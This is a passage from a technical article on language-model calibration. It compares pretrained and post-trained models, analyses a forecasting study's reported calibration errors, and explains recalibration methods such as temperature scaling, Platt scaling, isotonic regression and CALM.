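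The results differed sharply between pretrained models that answered immediately and everything else:

| | Immediate answer | Chain of thought (mathematics only) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models | Nearly all well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained models | Many miscalibrated, typically overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Pretrained models were about equally well calibrated with short answers and full sentences, as the theory predicts if calibration depends on meaning and not on wording. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Estimating confidence from 50 replies adds noise (an estimate of a true 70% would have a standard deviation of about 6 points), but this noise tends to make a calibrated model look slightly overconfident, so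 it can't explain why so many models looked calibrated.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference tuning or reinforcement learning, since neither uses a proper scoring rule. Suppose training gives a model one point for each correct answer, and the model must choose between an answer that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time. It maximizes its expected reward by giving the first answer with probability 1. That makes it overconfident, but the reward doesn't penalize overconfidence.

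Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from the same lineage to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. Mistral-7B-v0.1 had only pretraining, zephyr-7b-sft-full added supervised fine-tuning, and zephyr-7b-dpo-full then added DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory well, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss and DPO replaces it. But the comparison covers only one lineage, and the DPO stage also changed the data, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the loss.

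The paper's abstract goes further, stating that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks this calibration", but the body of the paper supports a weaker claim. Many, but not all, of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and the theory allows for a post-trained model that happens to be calibrated.

### Why reasoning breaks calibration

Without any post-training, pretrained models that were calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer at once lost that calibration when they used chain-of-thought reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues predicted this, because a model that needs several steps to solve a problem usually can't estimate at the start what its answer will be. Without that estimate, it can't learn the adjustment that would calibrate it.

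An example shows how these models can be underconfident. Suppose 30 of a model's 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, and the other 20 reach different wrong answers. The most common answer is right, but its sampled frequency, which serves as the confidence, is only 60%. If this happens on nearly all problems, the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time at a confidence of about 60%. That is a fair estimate of how often a single attempt succeeds, but it is much too low for the most common answer.

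They also tested the condition about prediction more directly. On GSM8K, they fine-tuned pretrained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, to give the distribution of their own final answers as soon as they saw the question. They trained only a small set of added weights (LoRA) so that the test would measure what was easy for the model to learn. In chain-of-thought settings, the fine-tuned model had to predict the answers that the reasoning would produce without doing the reasoning first.

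With three response styles, this gave 15 cases. The better the fine-tuned model could predict the original model's answers, the better calibrated the original model was. Nearly all the cases with poor prediction and poor calibration involved chain of thought, so the correlation partly repeats the earlier finding. The new evidence comes from the smallest model, which also had a high calibration error when it answered in full sentences and was bad at predicting its own answers. This is an exception to the claim that pretrained models of every size are calibrated, but the theory accounts for it.

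This test doesn't require the correct answers, so a developer could in principle use it to predict whether a pretrained model will be calibrated on questions that nobody has answered yet, provided the questions resemble the model's training text.

### The earlier evidence from multiple choice

The view is older than this theory. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four pretrained models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from several collections, including BIG-Bench, a large and varied set of tasks, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Each question had lettered options, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each letter.

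The largest models were well calibrated in this format, and calibration improved with model size and when the prompt contained a few solved examples. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) followed calibration through pretraining and later training, and Nakkiran and colleagues also cite it for the improvement with size on multiple choice. In their own tests with open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend. Their theory has no explicit role for model size, so it does not explain why smaller models should do worse with lettered options.

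Kadavath and colleagues also tested open questions, which have no lettered options. They had a model propose an answer and then judge whether it was true, and they used the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt contained examples, but less so without them.

The researchers looked only briefly at models after RLHF. These models seemed badly miscalibrated at first, but temperature scaling with a single *temperature* of 2.5 made their probabilities less extreme and largely repaired their calibration on several sets of questions. With two options, this temperature turns 99% into 86% and 90% into 71%.

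Raising the temperature never changes the order of the options, so it can't restore information lost in training. Its success in improving calibration suggests that RLHF had mainly made the model's probabilities too extreme, and by a similar amount on different sets of questions. This damage is milder than "post-training ruins calibration" implies.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows the best-known example of this change in two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, one for the pretrained model and one for the model after reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization). The pretrained model's points lie close to the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074. OpenAI also found that the two models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, so a general loss of ability is an unlikely cause.

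The pretrained model's ECE of 0.007 probably makes it look better calibrated than other measures would. The diagrams include the probabilities of all four options. On an easy question, three of the four get probabilities near zero and turn out to be wrong, which adds three well-calibrated predictions. If the ECE covers the same predictions, these lower it. Kadavath and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating ECE from the most likely option only. The comparison between the two GPT-4 models is still fair, since both diagrams use the same questions and method. But OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about the training, so it's impossible to tell which part of post-training worsened the model's calibration.

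Tian and colleagues found a similar change in an open model, Llama-70B, where RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) starts from this pattern and uses pretrained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as a reference for correcting the confidence of their post-trained versions.

### Llama 2 under paraphrase

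A calibrated model should be about equally sure of its answer however someone words the question. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared two 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, one only pretrained and one that Meta had turned into a chatbot with RLHF. The test used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another collection of factual questions. The models gave 12 replies per question, either all to one wording or spread over up to six paraphrases. The more the replies differed in meaning, the higher the model's measured uncertainty.

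Cox and colleagues report their results as "calibration", but they measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%. AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, so a model that gave 51% confidence to every right answer and 50% to every wrong one would get a perfect score despite being badly calibrated.

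| | Pretrained, one wording | Pretrained, six wordings | Chat, one wording | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% | 68.1% | 73.1% |

Paraphrasing made little difference to the pretrained model but helped the chat model enough to close about half of the gap between them. The chat model's replies also varied more with the wording. With two wordings and six replies to each, differences between wordings made up 38% of the variation in its TriviaQA replies, against 34% for the pretrained model. On Natural Questions, the figures were 32% and 26%. Cox and colleagues estimate that the figure would be about 17% if wording had no effect, so it had a considerable effect on the pretrained model's replies too.

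They conclude that the pretrained model is well calibrated on each wording, but AUROC can't show that. The experiment does provide evidence of a different kind of damage. If RLHF had only exaggerated the model's probabilities, as the success of a single temperature suggests, the order of the answers would have stayed the same, and a measure of uncertainty that fully captured that order would give the same AUROC. But part of the drop in AUROC may come from the method. If the chat model gives 12 identical replies to each of many questions, those questions all tie at zero uncertainty, even if the underlying probabilities still differ. The sampling temperature of 0.6 makes such ties more common.

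Raising the temperature also has a drawback for sampled answers. Rescaling the letter probabilities on a multiple-choice question doesn't change the model's choice, but when a model writes out its answer, a higher temperature changes the answer. Cox and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 that the temperatures that improved AUROC also lowered accuracy, while paraphrasing improved AUROC without lowering accuracy.

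### Where the theory stops

In theory, only some kinds of post-training should harm calibration. The theory predicts that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model calibrated, at least on questions like those in the fine-tuning data. Miscalibration should begin when a model is trained on objectives that are not proper scoring rules. These objectives also have other problems, such as biased reward models.

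Even a pretrained model is calibrated only under favourable conditions. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell significantly. They also stress that the model must see the options before it chooses. The theory explains some of this, since it applies only to questions that resemble the training text, but "resemble" is so vague that many failures could be explained this way. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that models could be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions don't resemble the training text. But Kadavath and colleagues had already found their models well calibrated on it with lettered options. The theory is compatible with either result, so TruthfulQA can't test it.

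Nearly all the evidence also comes from multiple-choice or short-answer questions. The method of Nakkiran and colleagues requires answers that a second model can group by meaning. This works when the answer is a city or a number, but it's unclear how to do it for a page of medical advice with twenty claims, some right and some wrong. Their theory covers only the probability of the most likely answer. Calibrating the whole distribution would take far more kinds of adjustment than a model could learn from a realistic amount of text.

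The argument doesn't apply to the probabilities that a model writes out. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting which number an author would write after a claim, and authors may be overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether calibrated statements of confidence could also emerge from training. The calibration of token probabilities is a poor guide to that of stated probabilities, since Tian and colleagues found that the stated ones were often better calibrated after RLHF. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that even at the highest temperature settings, models still preferred phrases that express certainty over phrases that express doubt, so the temperature adjustment that repairs token probabilities doesn't make a model sound less sure.

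None of these experiments involved forecasts of future events. Pretraining data includes many texts about past elections and rocket launches, but none that report the outcomes of future ones, so the training loss can't have directly corrected the model's probabilities for those events. The experiments therefore don't show whether calibration on trivia carries over to forecasts.

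## The view that fine-tuning and ensembling improve calibration without aiming at it

In 2024, Halawi and colleagues asked chatbots such as GPT-4 directly for the probabilities of future events, and the answers were poorly calibrated. They then built a forecasting system around two versions of GPT-4, and its forecasts were close to calibrated. They credited fine-tuning and ensembling, and wrote that the system had improved "without undergoing specific training for calibration".

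### How the system makes a forecast

The study used 5,516 yes-or-no questions from five forecasting platforms: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open, INFER, Polymarket and Manifold. Of these, 3,762 were for training, 840 for choosing the system's settings (the *validation set*) and 914 for the final test. All the test questions opened after 1 June 2023, and all the others had resolved by then. The models' training data ended in April 2023 or earlier. To check that the data contained no later information, Halawi and colleagues asked the models about 20 major events from June to September 2023. The answers were all either some form of "I don't know" or made up.

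The system forecast each question on up to five simulated dates, using only news published by each date. The dates are close together at first and then spread out. For a question open for 70 days, about the average, they fall roughly on days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. The researchers left out any date after the question had resolved.

On each date, the system works as follows:

1. GPT-4-1106-Preview, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, writes search queries, and the system uses them to collect articles from two news services.
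2. GPT-3.5 rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The system drops articles rated 3 or lower, and GPT-3.5 summarizes the rest.
3. GPT-4-1106-Preview reads the 15 most relevant summaries and makes three forecasts, each with a different prompt. A fine-tuned copy of GPT-4-0613, an older version, reads the same summaries and makes three more forecasts from a single, shorter prompt.
4. The system combines the six forecasts into one.

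Each forecast is a number that the model writes after its reasoning, so the study is about stated probabilities.

Halawi and colleagues combine six forecasts using what they call a trimmed mean, although a standard trimmed mean discards extreme values completely. They start with equal weights, then halve the weight of the forecast furthest from the median and divide the removed weight among the other five. Suppose the forecasts are 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 60%. The ordinary mean is 20% and the median is 12.5%. Their method halves the weight of the 60% forecast and gives 16%.

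### Before and after

For comparison, Halawi and colleagues tested 14 models *zero-shot*, with a prompt that gave the question and its background but no news, and asked only for a number. They drew reliability diagrams for five of the models and described these models as not well calibrated. The curves for the full system and the human crowd were near the diagonal on both the validation and test sets.

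They gave no calibration errors for the zero-shot models, so the claim of improvement depends on comparing the diagrams by eye. For some of the models, the Brier scores provide a second line of evidence. A forecaster who gave the overall base rate of 37% on every question would have scored 0.234, Halawi and colleagues calculated. The Brier score equals uncertainty minus resolution plus the squared RMS calibration error, and the uncertainty here is about 0.234. Resolution can't be negative, so a model that scores worse than 0.234 must have a squared calibration error at least as large as the difference:

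| Zero-shot model | Brier score | Lowest possible RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.353 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.283 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 | 0.274 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-Pro | 0.243 | 0.09 |
| Claude-2.1 | 0.220 | 0 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 0.208 | 0 |

Ignoring sampling noise, these limits confirm that the weaker models were miscalibrated, some of them badly. But they don't show whether GPT-4-1106-Preview, the model the system used, was miscalibrated. It scored better than the base rate, so its calibration error could be anything from zero to the square root of its Brier score. The evidence that it was poorly calibrated is its curve in the diagram.

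### The underconfidence that remained

Most of the system's remaining calibration error on the validation questions was underconfidence. Events it forecast at near 0% happened less often than forecast, and events it forecast at near 100% happened more often. Halawi and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught GPT-4 to hedge. One of their examples is whether Kevin McCarthy would resign from the US House of Representatives by 30 November 2023. By that day the crowd's forecast had fallen to 1%. The fine-tuned model still gave 20%, although it had articles from the same day reporting that he had made no announcement.

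They also presented the study on LessWrong, a discussion site, where a commenter argued that the McCarthy forecast was a failure of reasoning, not calibration, because the model didn't seem to realize that its news was from the day of the deadline. Halawi and colleagues called this a good point and warned against drawing strong conclusions from hand-picked examples. They added that avoiding extreme probabilities doesn't necessarily harm calibration. A forecaster who gave the base rate of 37% on every question would still be calibrated.

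Events that the system forecast at near 0% happened even less often than predicted, which is evidence of underconfidence. The system also rarely gave low probabilities, but that alone wouldn't show this. Safety training is one possible cause of the underconfidence. The ensemble is another, because averaging tends to pull forecasts toward the middle.

Halawi and colleagues also tried to correct the finished system with binning and isotonic regression, two standard methods that replace a forecast with the frequency observed among similar forecasts, but neither improved performance. The remaining miscalibration was therefore either small or too irregular to estimate from the available questions. They didn't try *extremizing*, which pushes every forecast away from 50% and corrects underconfidence more directly.

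The remarks on underconfidence and on these corrections appear in the paper's first version, from February 2024, but not in the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The underconfidence may differ on the test questions, since at least one other pattern from the validation set nearly disappeared there. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system's Brier score was better than the crowd's by 0.047 on the validation set (0.199 versus 0.246) but by only 0.002 on the test set (0.238 versus 0.240).

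### How much of the training was aimed at calibration

People rarely write down good reasoning for their forecasts, so Halawi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on reasoning written by other models. For each training question and date, they collected two sets of articles. GPT-4-1106-Preview and Claude-2.1, a model from Anthropic, then made forecasts from each set using four different prompts. That gave 16 forecasts for each question and date, and 73,632 in total. The researchers kept only 13,253 of these (18%), using two rules:

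- The forecast had to have a better Brier score than the crowd's.
- It had to be within 15 percentage points of the crowd's forecast.

They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's and trained the new model to write this average. To save money, they trained GPT-4-0613 on only the 6,000 most recent examples.

Keeping every forecast that beat the crowd would have encouraged overconfidence. Suppose the crowd gives 70% and a model gives 99%. The model beats the crowd if the event happens and loses if it doesn't, so the new model would see bold forecasts only when they had turned out to be right. The 15-point limit removes the boldest forecasts, and the averaging halves the distance between the others and the crowd. The table shows how the rules work for two crowd forecasts:

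| Crowd forecast | Did the event happen? | Forecasts kept | Number the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Yes | 70% to 85% | 70% to 77.5% |
| 70% | No | 55% to 70% | 62.5% to 70% |
| 10% | Yes | 10% to 25% | 10% to 17.5% |
| 10% | No | 0% to 10% | 5% to 10% |

The rules keep every target within 7.5 points of the crowd's forecast, so the model learned in part to imitate the crowd, which was well calibrated. The targets still contain some hindsight, because they always move from the crowd's forecast toward the actual outcome.

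Halawi and colleagues say they added the 15-point limit and the averaging to reduce overconfidence. In the conference version, they also say they didn't train the model on outcomes alone because this can make it miscalibrated. They don't explain how, but one likely problem is that every target would be 0 or 1, so a model could learn to give one of those two numbers even when it had good grounds for 70%.

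The prompts were aimed at calibration too. Halawi and colleagues had noticed overconfidence, among other problems, in the zero-shot tests, and they designed the best prompt partly to fix it. The prompt has the model weigh the reasons on each side, write an initial probability, and then consider whether that number is too confident or not confident enough, and how often such events usually happen, before giving its final forecast.

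The fine-tuned model doesn't receive these instructions, but it learned the habit from the reasoning in its training data. Asked whether Israel would openly carry out a deadly attack on Iran before 2024, the fine-tuned model in one reply first estimated 20%, then checked whether this was too confident and lowered it to 15%. The event didn't happen.

The researchers chose the reasoning prompts, the number of articles and the ensembling method by their Brier scores on the validation set. Miscalibration worsens a Brier score, so even these choices favoured calibration to some extent.

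The phrase "without undergoing specific training for calibration" is true only in a narrow sense. The fine-tuning used no measure of calibration as its objective, and the final system has no correction fitted to its forecasts. But its designers deliberately took several steps to reduce overconfidence and used a calibrated crowd's forecasts as a guide. The study doesn't show that fine-tuning on good forecasts improves calibration by itself. A model trained on the same reasoning with its original forecasts, before they were averaged with the crowd's, would have been a useful comparison. The result would also be relevant to anyone who wants to train on questions that have no crowd forecast.

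### Which part of the system made the difference

The full system differs from a zero-shot model in at least four ways: it has news, better prompts, a fine-tuned model and an ensemble. To see how much each part contributed, Halawi and colleagues tested versions of the system with some parts missing. They reported only the Brier score and accuracy of these versions:

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
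| Full system | 0.179 |
| Only fine-tuned GPT-4-0613 makes forecasts | 0.182 |
| Only fine-tuned GPT-3.5 makes forecasts | 0.183 |
| Only GPT-4-1106-Preview makes forecasts (no fine-tuning) | 0.186 |
| The same, without news | 0.206 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview, zero-shot | 0.208 |

Removing news had by far the largest effect, worsening the score by 0.020. Removing the fine-tuned model worsened it by 0.007. Without either, the system did only 0.002 better than the zero-shot model, so the better prompts added little on their own. The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.006, but Halawi and colleagues warn that these are probably too small, because forecasts of the same question on different dates aren't independent.

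The 0.007 figure may not be a good estimate of the effect of fine-tuning. GPT-4-0613 was the weaker of the two models before fine-tuning, scoring 0.219 zero-shot, but did slightly better than GPT-4-1106-Preview afterward. The table has no entry for GPT-4-0613 with news but without fine-tuning, which would be the direct comparison.

More importantly, these scores don't show whether calibration improved. The gain of 0.007 could come entirely from better refinement. It could also come entirely from better calibration, for example if the RMS calibration error fell from 0.093 to 0.04.

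News alone could also improve a model's calibration. Suppose a model writes "90%" whenever the evidence seems to favour one side. These forecasts might come true 70% of the time without recent information and 88% of the time with 15 relevant news summaries. The model would be much better calibrated with the summaries, even though it chose its numbers in the same way. Halawi and colleagues credit fine-tuning and ensembling with the improved calibration, but news improved the Brier score the most.

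The effect of ensembling is easier to estimate. For six forecasts $f_1,\dots,f_6$ of an event with outcome *o*, let $\bar f$ be their ordinary mean. Then

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}(f_j-o)^2=(\bar f-o)^2+\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}(f_j-\bar f)^2$$

The left side is the average score of the individual forecasts. The first term on the right is the score of their mean, and the last term is the variance of the forecasts. Averaging therefore improves the score by exactly the amount of this variance. On the validation set, Halawi and colleagues found the following scores:

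| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Individual forecasts, on average | 0.1676 |
| Mean | 0.1656 |
| Geometric mean | 0.1655 |
| Median | 0.1651 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.1649 |
| GPT-4 reads all six replies and writes a combined forecast | 0.1691 |

The mean beat the individual forecasts by 0.0020, and the square root of 0.0020 is 0.045, so averaging moved a typical forecast by only four or five percentage points. Changes that small are unlikely to make a badly calibrated forecaster well calibrated, so the ensemble was probably not the main cause of the improvement. The trimmed mean performed best and became part of the system, but it was only 0.0007 better than the ordinary mean.

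In the zero-shot tests, an ensemble that took a trimmed mean of the models' forecasts scored 0.208, the same as GPT-4-1106-Preview alone. Halawi and colleagues plotted the ensemble's curve alongside those of the individual models but didn't say whether it was better calibrated than they were.

They already had the forecasts from every version of the system, so they could have calculated each version's calibration error without running any model again. That would have largely separated the effects of news, fine-tuning and ensembling.

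### Models that had already been through post-training

The "base models" in this study are all instruction-tuned, and Halawi and colleagues said in the LessWrong discussion that they hadn't tried models without instruction tuning or RLHF. The study therefore provides no evidence about models that have only been pretrained, and it doesn't contradict Nakkiran and colleagues. Post-training could have worsened GPT-4's calibration, and the forecasting system could then have partly restored it.

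Nakkiran and colleagues also don't expect the kind of fine-tuning used in this study to harm calibration, since it is supervised and its targets are close to the forecasts of a calibrated crowd. But their theory doesn't cover stated probabilities, which Halawi and colleagues studied.

The study does show that a system built from post-trained models can produce nearly calibrated forecasts of events that couldn't have appeared in the models' training data.

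### The reported calibration errors

Halawi and colleagues give only two calibration errors on the test set, an RMS error of 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd. They describe both the system and the crowd as well calibrated. An error of 0.42 would be very large, the same as that of a forecaster who gave a 42% chance to each of many events, none of which happened. Zou and colleagues had found an error of only 8% for a human crowd on similar questions, and Halawi and colleagues cite that study as agreeing with their own result.

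The two figures nearly equal the square roots of the Brier scores, and the square root of the Brier score is the highest value that the RMS calibration error can take:

| | Brier score | Square root | Reported RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.179 | 0.423 | 0.42 |
| Crowd | 0.149 | 0.386 | 0.38 |

The square root of the crowd's Brier score would normally round to 0.39. But the February version of the paper also gives that score as 0.146 in one place, which has a square root of 0.382. Cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding would also give 0.42 and 0.38.

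An error this close to the ceiling is incompatible with a curve near the diagonal. The squared RMS error would account for 0.176 of the system's Brier score of 0.179, leaving only 0.003 for refinement. Events with similar forecasts would then almost all have had the same outcome, and every well-filled point in the reliability diagram would be near the bottom or the top, far from the diagonal. Recalibration would reduce the Brier score from 0.179 to about 0.003, easily beating the crowd. Yet binning and isotonic regression didn't improve the system at all.

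The most likely explanation is that the reported figures are not calibration errors. Without binning, or with each forecast in its own bin, the calculation gives the root mean square error of the individual forecasts, which is the square root of the Brier score. Putting just two forecasts in each bin would lower the error of a calibrated forecaster with the system's Brier score to about 0.30. This is an inference from the numbers, since neither version of the paper describes the bins.

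A misplaced decimal point is another possibility. Errors of 0.042 and 0.038 would fit the diagrams well, and with 914 questions in ten equal bins, sampling noise alone could produce errors of about that size. Halawi and colleagues made a similar slip in their LessWrong post, where they write that the best zero-shot models beat random guessing by more than 0.3. This is impossible because random guessing scores 0.25. The corresponding figure in the paper is 0.02.

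But if the true errors were 0.042 and 0.038, it would be a coincidence that moving the decimal point turned both into the square roots of the corresponding Brier scores. If the errors could have been anything from 0.02 to 0.08, the chance of two such matches would be well under 1%. Missing bins are therefore a more likely explanation than a misplaced decimal point, though the decimal point could still be the cause.

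If the figures are the square roots of Brier scores, the gap between 0.42 and 0.38 reflects only the crowd's better Brier score and gives no further information about calibration. If the decimal point is wrong, the system was almost as well calibrated as the crowd. Either way, 0.42 is not comparable with the calibration errors in other papers.

The same figures appear in the February version, the LessWrong post and the conference version. Halawi and colleagues submitted their code and data with the conference paper, so recalculating the errors from the saved forecasts and stating the bins used could settle the question.

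## The view that calibration has to be trained for or fitted afterwards

Calibration can improve by accident during training, but such gains are unreliable. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first used ordinary RLVR, whose reward does not depend on the model's confidence, and the ECE of the model's stated probabilities fell from 0.53 to 0.37.

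The lower ECE reflects a rise in accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, not better calibration. The new ECE of 0.37 equals the share of wrong answers, as happens when a model assigns 100% confidence to every answer. The model's Brier score was also 0.37, as this explanation predicts, and its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. On six other sets of questions, where accuracy hardly changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

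Results like this are the main argument for aiming at calibration directly, either by correcting a finished model's probabilities or by changing what the model trains on.

### Fitting a correction to a finished model

Recalibration adjusts a model's probabilities without changing the model. A developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's probability and the outcome for each, and fits a rule that makes the probabilities match the outcomes better. The developer then applies the rule to new questions.

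*Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a number *T* before converting them to probabilities. If option *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability becomes

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on the labelled questions. A *T* above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme and a *T* below 1 makes them more extreme, but neither changes which option has the highest probability.

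*Platt scaling*, named after the computer scientist John Platt, adjusts a single probability *p*, such as the chance that an answer is right or that an event will happen. It converts *p* to *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. It then multiplies the log-odds by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result back to a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$:

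$$p'=\sigma\left(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to 100 events, of which 67 happen, and 10% to another 100, of which 18 happen. With only two different forecasts, the values of *a* and *b* with the lowest log loss reproduce both frequencies exactly. The log-odds of 90% and 10% are 2.197 and −2.197, and those of 67% and 18% are 0.708 and −1.516, so

$$2.197a+b=0.708,\qquad -2.197a+b=-1.516$$

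The solution is *a* = 0.506 and *b* = −0.404. The same two numbers then correct any other forecast:

| Original forecast | Log-odds | Times *a*, plus *b* | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.197 | 0.708 | 67% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.025 | 51% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.404 | 40% |
| 30% | −0.847 | −0.833 | 30% |
| 10% | −2.197 | −1.516 | 18% |

This forecaster was overconfident and leaned toward "yes". An *a* below 1 corrects the overconfidence, and a negative *b* corrects the lean. For yes-or-no forecasts, temperature scaling is the case in which *b* is zero and *a* is 1/*T*. It always leaves 50% at 50%, so it can't correct a lean. Extremizing is the case in which *b* is zero and *a* is above 1.

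Unlike temperature and Platt scaling, *histogram binning* does not assume that one smooth curve fits the errors. It sorts the labelled predictions into bins by probability and replaces every new probability with the observed frequency in its bin. If answers with 60% to 70% confidence were right 52% of the time, all new answers in that range get 52%.

*Isotonic regression* also uses observed frequencies, but it forms the groups itself, so that a higher original probability never gets a lower corrected one. Suppose a model was right on 60% of its answers at 70% confidence, 72% at 80% confidence and 66% at 90% confidence. The frequency falls between the last two groups, so isotonic regression merges them and, if they are the same size, gives both 69%.

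### Labelled data and new questions

Temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions needs the model's raw scores and the correct option for each question. The other methods need only a probability and a record of whether the answer was right, so they also work on stated probabilities and sampled frequencies.

More flexible methods need more labels. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling two, and every labelled question helps to estimate them. Histogram binning with ten bins estimates ten numbers and needs about 1,000 labelled questions to keep the sampling noise in each bin to around 5 percentage points. A shortage of data may be one reason binning and isotonic regression didn't improve the forecasting system of Halawi and colleagues.

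The best method also depends on which probabilities need correcting. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) compared all four methods on nine models that reason at length before answering. Isotonic regression clearly beat the others at correcting token probabilities. At correcting the output of a small predictor trained on the model's internal state, isotonic regression did about as well as temperature and Platt scaling, and better than binning.

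A larger problem is that a correction fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to its answers to both trivia and law questions, but is right on 80% of the trivia and 50% of the law. A correction fitted to trivia turns 90% into 80%, which is still 30 points too high for law. No correction based only on the probability can fix both, because the input is 90% in both cases.

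Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, measured this effect by fitting temperatures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of four question-answering datasets and applying them to the others. The ECE was on average 0.089 worse than with a temperature fitted to the dataset being tested. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found the same problem on multiple-choice questions. With temperatures fitted to similar questions, four models had ECEs between 0.02 and 0.06. With temperatures fitted to Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and responses, the ECEs were between 0.06 and 0.27, and two of the models were less well calibrated than with no correction.

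A single temperature sometimes works across different sets of questions. Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected an RLHF model's calibration on several sets with a temperature of 2.5. But a developer needs labels from new questions to know whether a temperature will transfer to them.

### A separate temperature for every token

One possible solution is to let the temperature depend on the text. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that only a few tokens in a written answer carry facts, so a single temperature fitted to all the tokens mostly reflects the others. They added one layer to a finished chat model. The layer uses the model's internal state to set a temperature for the next token.

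They trained this layer on general instructions and responses, unrelated to the test questions. Where the chat model's most likely token matched the training response, they used the usual log loss. Where it didn't match, the loss pushed the model toward giving every token the same probability. The table shows the resulting ECEs:

| Model | Correction | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
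| Llama-2-7b-Chat | None | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| | Single temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| | Adaptive temperature | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | None | 0.141 | 0.272 | 0.372 |
| | Single temperature | 0.093 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| | Adaptive temperature | 0.050 | 0.254 | 0.165 |

The adaptive method transferred much better than a single temperature, though it hardly helped Qwen on TriviaQA. The test questions somewhat influenced the method. A weight in the loss controls how strongly the method lowers confidence, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 improved calibration on MMLU but worsened the results on TriviaQA. Xie and colleagues did not try higher values.

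A lower ECE didn't always mean better probabilities. For the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on TriviaQA, the adaptive method cut the ECE from 0.150 to 0.061, but the Brier score stayed at 0.200. Using a single temperature cut the ECE almost as much, to 0.065, and lowered the Brier score to 0.185. The adaptive method had probably lost some of the information that separated right answers from wrong ones.

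### Changing the model instead of its output

Jin and colleagues suspected that for some models no single temperature works everywhere, and that it would be better to train a model for which one does. Their method, CALM, is a *bilevel optimization*, meaning that one optimization problem sits inside another:

- The inner problem is ordinary fine-tuning on example answers with log loss, except that each token in the vocabulary has its own multiplier and shift, which adjust its raw score.
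- The outer problem is to choose the multipliers and shifts that give the model's predictions on held-out questions the highest *entropy*. Entropy is a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options.

The inner problem stops the outer one from making every prediction uniform. Solving both problems exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so CALM approximates the inner solution with a few training steps at a time.

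Jin and colleagues tested CALM on four models that had been through preference tuning. They trained on Alpaca and tested on 3,000 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | ECE before | ECE with temperature from Alpaca | ECE with CALM | Accuracy before | Accuracy with CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 66.8% | 64.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
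| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 59.8% | 51.6% |

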